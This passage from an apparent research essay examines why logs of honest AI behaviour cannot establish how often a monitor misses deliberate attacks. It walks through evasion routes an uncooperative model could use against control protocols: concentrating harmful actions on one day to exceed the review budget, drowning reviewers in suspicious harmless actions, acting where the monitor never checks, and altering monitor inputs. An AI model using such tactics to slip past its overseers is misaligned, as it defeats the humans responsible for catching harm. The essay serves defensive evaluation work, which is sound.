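worst-case miss rate = highest average of m(x) that any available strategy achieves

The average-case miss rate is 137 of 1,000, or 13.7%. A model that only ever weakened security settings would escape the monitor 90% of the time, so the worst-case miss rate is at least about that high.

An analyst can estimate the 90% by reweighting the log, giving each of the ten security cases a weight of 100 and the others zero. But if the model could also plant a flaw to exploit later, which no agent in the log ever did, the log would have no such case to weight. Logging more honest actions wouldn't supply one.

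Looking for the worst possible weights doesn't help either. The worst-case miss rate is 0% if the monitor caught every harmful action in the log, and 100% if it missed even one, because all the weight can go on that case. Analysts can avoid the 100% result by considering only mixes within a set distance of the logged mix, but the result then depends on how they measure distance. Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, point out that one common measure, the KL divergence, is infinite for any mix that includes a case absent from the original data. They instead use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far cases would have to move to turn one mix into the other, so it allows for unseen cases that resemble logged ones. This could cover modest changes in honest behaviour, but an uncooperative model has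 no reason to stay within the chosen distance.

### Two worlds with the same data

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove a general version of this limit for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Their proof uses an example with two choices for each player. Here the numbers are recast as the share of harmful attempts that a protocol catches:

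| | Model uses strategy 1 | Model uses strategy 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Protocol A | 25% | 50% |
| Protocol B | Not in the data | 75% |

If the missing number is 0%, the developer should choose protocol A, which catches at least 25% whatever the model does. If it is 100%, protocol B is much better, because it catches at least 75%. The data are identical in both cases, so no method can reliably tell which protocol to choose, "no matter how many data are collected". An honest log is less informative than this table because it may contain neither strategy. If it did contain strategy 1, replay could fill in the missing number.

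Cui and Du show that the data must cover everything the opponent could do against the best protocol, and every other protocol against the opponent's best strategy. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) still relies on a similar condition. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) shows that in some games the data only have to cover the opponent's response that looks strongest under an optimistic estimate. This weaker requirement probably doesn't help much with honest logs, since a strategy with no data can look as strong as the analyst's assumptions allow.

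Worst-case estimates from old data are possible if the data are rich enough. Abe and Kaneko (2020), in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, estimate how far a pair of strategies is from a pair in which neither player could gain by switching strategies. According to Cui and Du, this work assumes that the data cover every combination of moves.

### The worst of many ordinary attempts

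A system can handle so many requests that some rare failure becomes likely, even if nobody adapts to the defences. This case falls between the average and the deliberately chosen worst. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a small test. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if every answer so far was a refusal. They then use the ten highest probabilities to fit a curve for how the highest values grow with the number of prompts, and extend it to larger numbers.

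Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological questions were within a factor of ten. A developer could use a similar method to estimate how bad the worst of next year's honest mistakes might be. But Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. The method therefore can't predict what a model would do if it were looking for the monitor's weaknesses.

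### False alarms on honest work

Log-based estimates of the false-positive rate on honest work hold for a control protocol under the same conditions as for a guardrail. Even an uncooperative model may do ordinary work nearly all the time, and the log contains many examples of such work.

Anthropic's coding-agent monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. If an agent made 50,000 similar calls a day and every flag went to a person, reviewers would see about 200 false alarms a day. With sampling error alone, the daily count could be anywhere from about 140 to 270, which is precise enough to plan staffing. The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic's own employees, so another company should replay its own log.

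This forecast covers only honest work. An uncooperative model could tire the reviewers or use up their time by taking harmless actions that look suspicious, though the developer would at least see the extra flags.

### Misses that honest logs don't contain

The miss rate doesn't carry over, because a log may contain no deliberate attempts. The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for rare cases such as coherent scheming. If no such case occurred, the log can't be used to estimate how often the monitor would miss one. The monitor missed or underrated any that did occur.

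OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is good evidence that the monitor catches problems people notice, but a model hiding its actions would try to keep people from noticing them.

Error rates measured on honest mistakes can also reflect the wrong ability. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among its 52 real cases of overstepping, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Catching a harmful command that a model has disguised depends on whether the monitor detects the danger at all. Anthropic said it had tuned this monitor for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, and that it did not, at the time, see models pursuing goals of their own in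 practice.

An uncooperative model can also choose actions that the monitor never checks, which in Anthropic's system include edits inside the user's project. Replaying the monitor leaves these actions out, but an estimate for the whole protocol has to include them.

If a log contains deliberate attempts, the known ones will mostly be those the old monitor caught. Suppose a model made 100 attempts and the old monitor caught 20. The new monitor catches 19 of those 20, so it appears to miss 5%. But if it catches only 8 of the other 80, its true miss rate is 73%. Those 80 look like ordinary work, so an analyst would probably count the 8 correct flags as false positives. Labelling a random sample of released actions would correct this for ordinary harm, but for deliberate attempts it works only if the reviewers can recognise actions designed to fool them.

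Replaying logs and rerunning agents can also give wrong estimates, because an uncooperative model that expects the new gate may change its behaviour before the gate first acts.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Developers can fill part of the gap by producing harmful actions on purpose. Suppose testers try three strategies, and the new monitor misses 6%, 15% and 40% of the attempts. Apart from sampling error, the worst-case miss rate is at least 40%. A fourth strategy could raise that figure but not lower it. Ten thousand more attempts with the first strategy would give a more precise estimate of the 6%, but would say nothing about strategies nobody has tried. (The highest of several noisy estimates also tends to be too high, so testers should try the worst strategy again on new cases.)

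Before making its monitor the default, Anthropic tested it with attacks by staff and outsiders, a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, and an analysis of real sessions. The monitor did at least as well as manual review on every measure. These results support using the monitor in place of an average user who clicks through permission prompts, which is the comparison Anthropic intended. They don't put an upper limit on how often a model actively trying to evade the monitor could succeed.

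### When cases compete for review

Many protocols allow only a fixed number of human reviews a day, so whether people check an action depends on the other actions that day. This can produce misses even if the monitor's scores are perfect. For example, if reviewers check ten actions a day and the monitor ranks every harmful action above every harmless one, they will still miss some harmful actions on any day with more than ten.

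| Pattern of harmful actions | Harmful actions | Reviewed | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One a day for 30 days | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| All on one day | 30 | 10 | 67% |

A log of occasional honest mistakes would look like the first row, but a model that had learned about the budget could choose the second. With a less accurate monitor, the model could also keep a harmful action from being reviewed by taking harmless actions that score higher. If the harmful action would rank fourth on an ordinary day, ten such harmless actions would push it to fourteenth, beyond the reviewers' limit.

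The analyst therefore has to replay whole days, including every action that competed for review. Replaying only a random tenth of each day's actions, but still with ten reviews, would increase the share of actions reviewed and make the protocol look far more thorough than it is.

Competition also complicates the statistics. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) studies an Indian health programme that sends automated voice messages to pregnant women and mothers of infants. Health workers can phone only a limited number of them each week, so whether one woman gets a call depends on the other women's scores. Standard tests assume that cases are independent, which would be true if a fixed score threshold decided who got a call, but isn't when the number of calls is fixed. The paper derives confidence intervals from randomised trials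 that are valid for large groups. It compares the people a rule selected with those it would have selected in the control group, which usually cut the width of the intervals by more than half. A developer with only a log can't make this comparison because there is no control group.

Changing the budget can make old review records much less useful, even if the monitor's ranking stays the same. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested rules that act on a fixed share of cases. In one comparison, the logged rule mostly acted on cases with above-average scores, and the new rule acted on the top 10%. Both rules used the same score, but the effective sample size was 6% of the log. It was 96% when the logged rule used the same cut-off as the new one.

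Li also found that plain weighting failed in 6.3% of settings when the analyst knew each case's chance of selection, and in 37–63% when the analyst had to estimate it. A developer who randomises some reviews should therefore record those probabilities. Even with perfect records, the estimate applies to the mix of cases in the log, and an uncooperative model can change that mix.

### Ray's bound for a limited attacker

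Ray gives a guarantee that allows for some deliberate evasion. The developer first uses examples of harmful actions to set the monitor's threshold, so that the chance of an unsafe run is at most δ when nobody is attacking. An attacker may then alter what the monitor reads, within a fixed limit, such as a maximum amount of added text. The robustness margin η is the largest increase in the chance of missing a harmful action that any permitted alteration can cause, at any threshold. For a run of H steps:

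expected risk ≤ δ + H × η, or 1 if that is smaller

The threshold limits the chance of missing a harmful action to δ ÷ H at each step, and the attacker can raise that chance by at most η. Over H steps, the chance of missing at least one harmful action is therefore at most δ + Hη, even if every proposed action is harmful.

For a 20-step run with a calibrated risk of 5%:

| Robustness margin | Upper limit on the risk |
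|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 7% |
| 1 percentage point | 25% |
| 5 percentage points | 100%, so no guarantee |

To keep the risk at 5% despite an attack, the developer must set a stricter threshold. Without an attacker, the monitor can miss at most 5% ÷ 20 = 0.25% of harmful actions at each step. A margin of 0.1 percentage points lowers this target to 0.15%. A margin of 0.25 points or more leaves no target above zero, so Ray's procedure blocks everything.

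Even the first target requires a lot of data. Ray's method needs at least 399 examples of harmful actions to set a threshold for a 0.25% miss rate, and at least 666 for 0.15%. With fewer examples, it again blocks everything. With Anthropic's 52 real cases, the lowest limit it could set on the miss rate would be 1.9% per step, or about 38% for a 20-step run.

The measured margins are far larger than those in the table. Ray tested one fixed alteration on 11 language-model judges with 35 harmful items. At the threshold tested, it clearly raised the miss rate for eight judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. One judge's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. With a margin of 20 points and a calibrated risk of 5%, the bound gives no guarantee for runs of five or more steps.

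An experiment like this gives only a lower bound on the margin, because the margin is the largest effect that any permitted alteration can have. Even if a thousand alterations each raised the miss rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, the next might raise it by 50. The guarantee requires an upper bound, which requires an argument that covers every permitted alteration.

Developers can sometimes make that argument by changing what the check depends on. Ray's example is a daily spending cap. If software adds up the payments and blocks any that would exceed the cap, nothing written for a language-model judge can change the result. This kind of check needs no estimate of a miss rate, but it works only for rules that software can test exactly.

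The bound also assumes that the harmful actions themselves resemble those used to set the threshold. Ray's attacker can change only how an action looks to the monitor, whereas an uncooperative model also chooses the action. The bound would therefore not cover a new kind of harm, even if the developer had proved an upper limit on the margin.

### Rejecting a monitor and approving one

Honest logs are still useful for control protocols. They already exist, while a new test campaign, as Zhao and colleagues point out, costs money and may not match deployment. The logs also contain the ordinary, messy work that testers find hard to imitate, so they are the best source for false-positive rates.

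The old logs are also useful for regression checks. If the new monitor misses several past incidents that the old one caught, the developer has found a weakness without running any attacks. Replaying the logs can also help compare two monitors fairly. The developer uses the replay to set each monitor's threshold so that both produce the same number of false alarms on honest work, then has testers attack both.

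The danger is that a precise estimate of the wrong quantity will reassure people. Suppose two monitors both wrongly flag 0.4% of honest actions:

| | Honest mistakes missed | Deliberate attempts missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monitor A | 10% | 70% |
| Monitor B | 17% | 30% |

A developer who compared the monitors on the log would choose monitor A, which is much worse against a model trying to evade it. A larger log would only make the developer more confident in that choice. Good results on logs from an honest model are therefore a reason to run adversarial tests, but are never enough by themselves to approve a control protocol.
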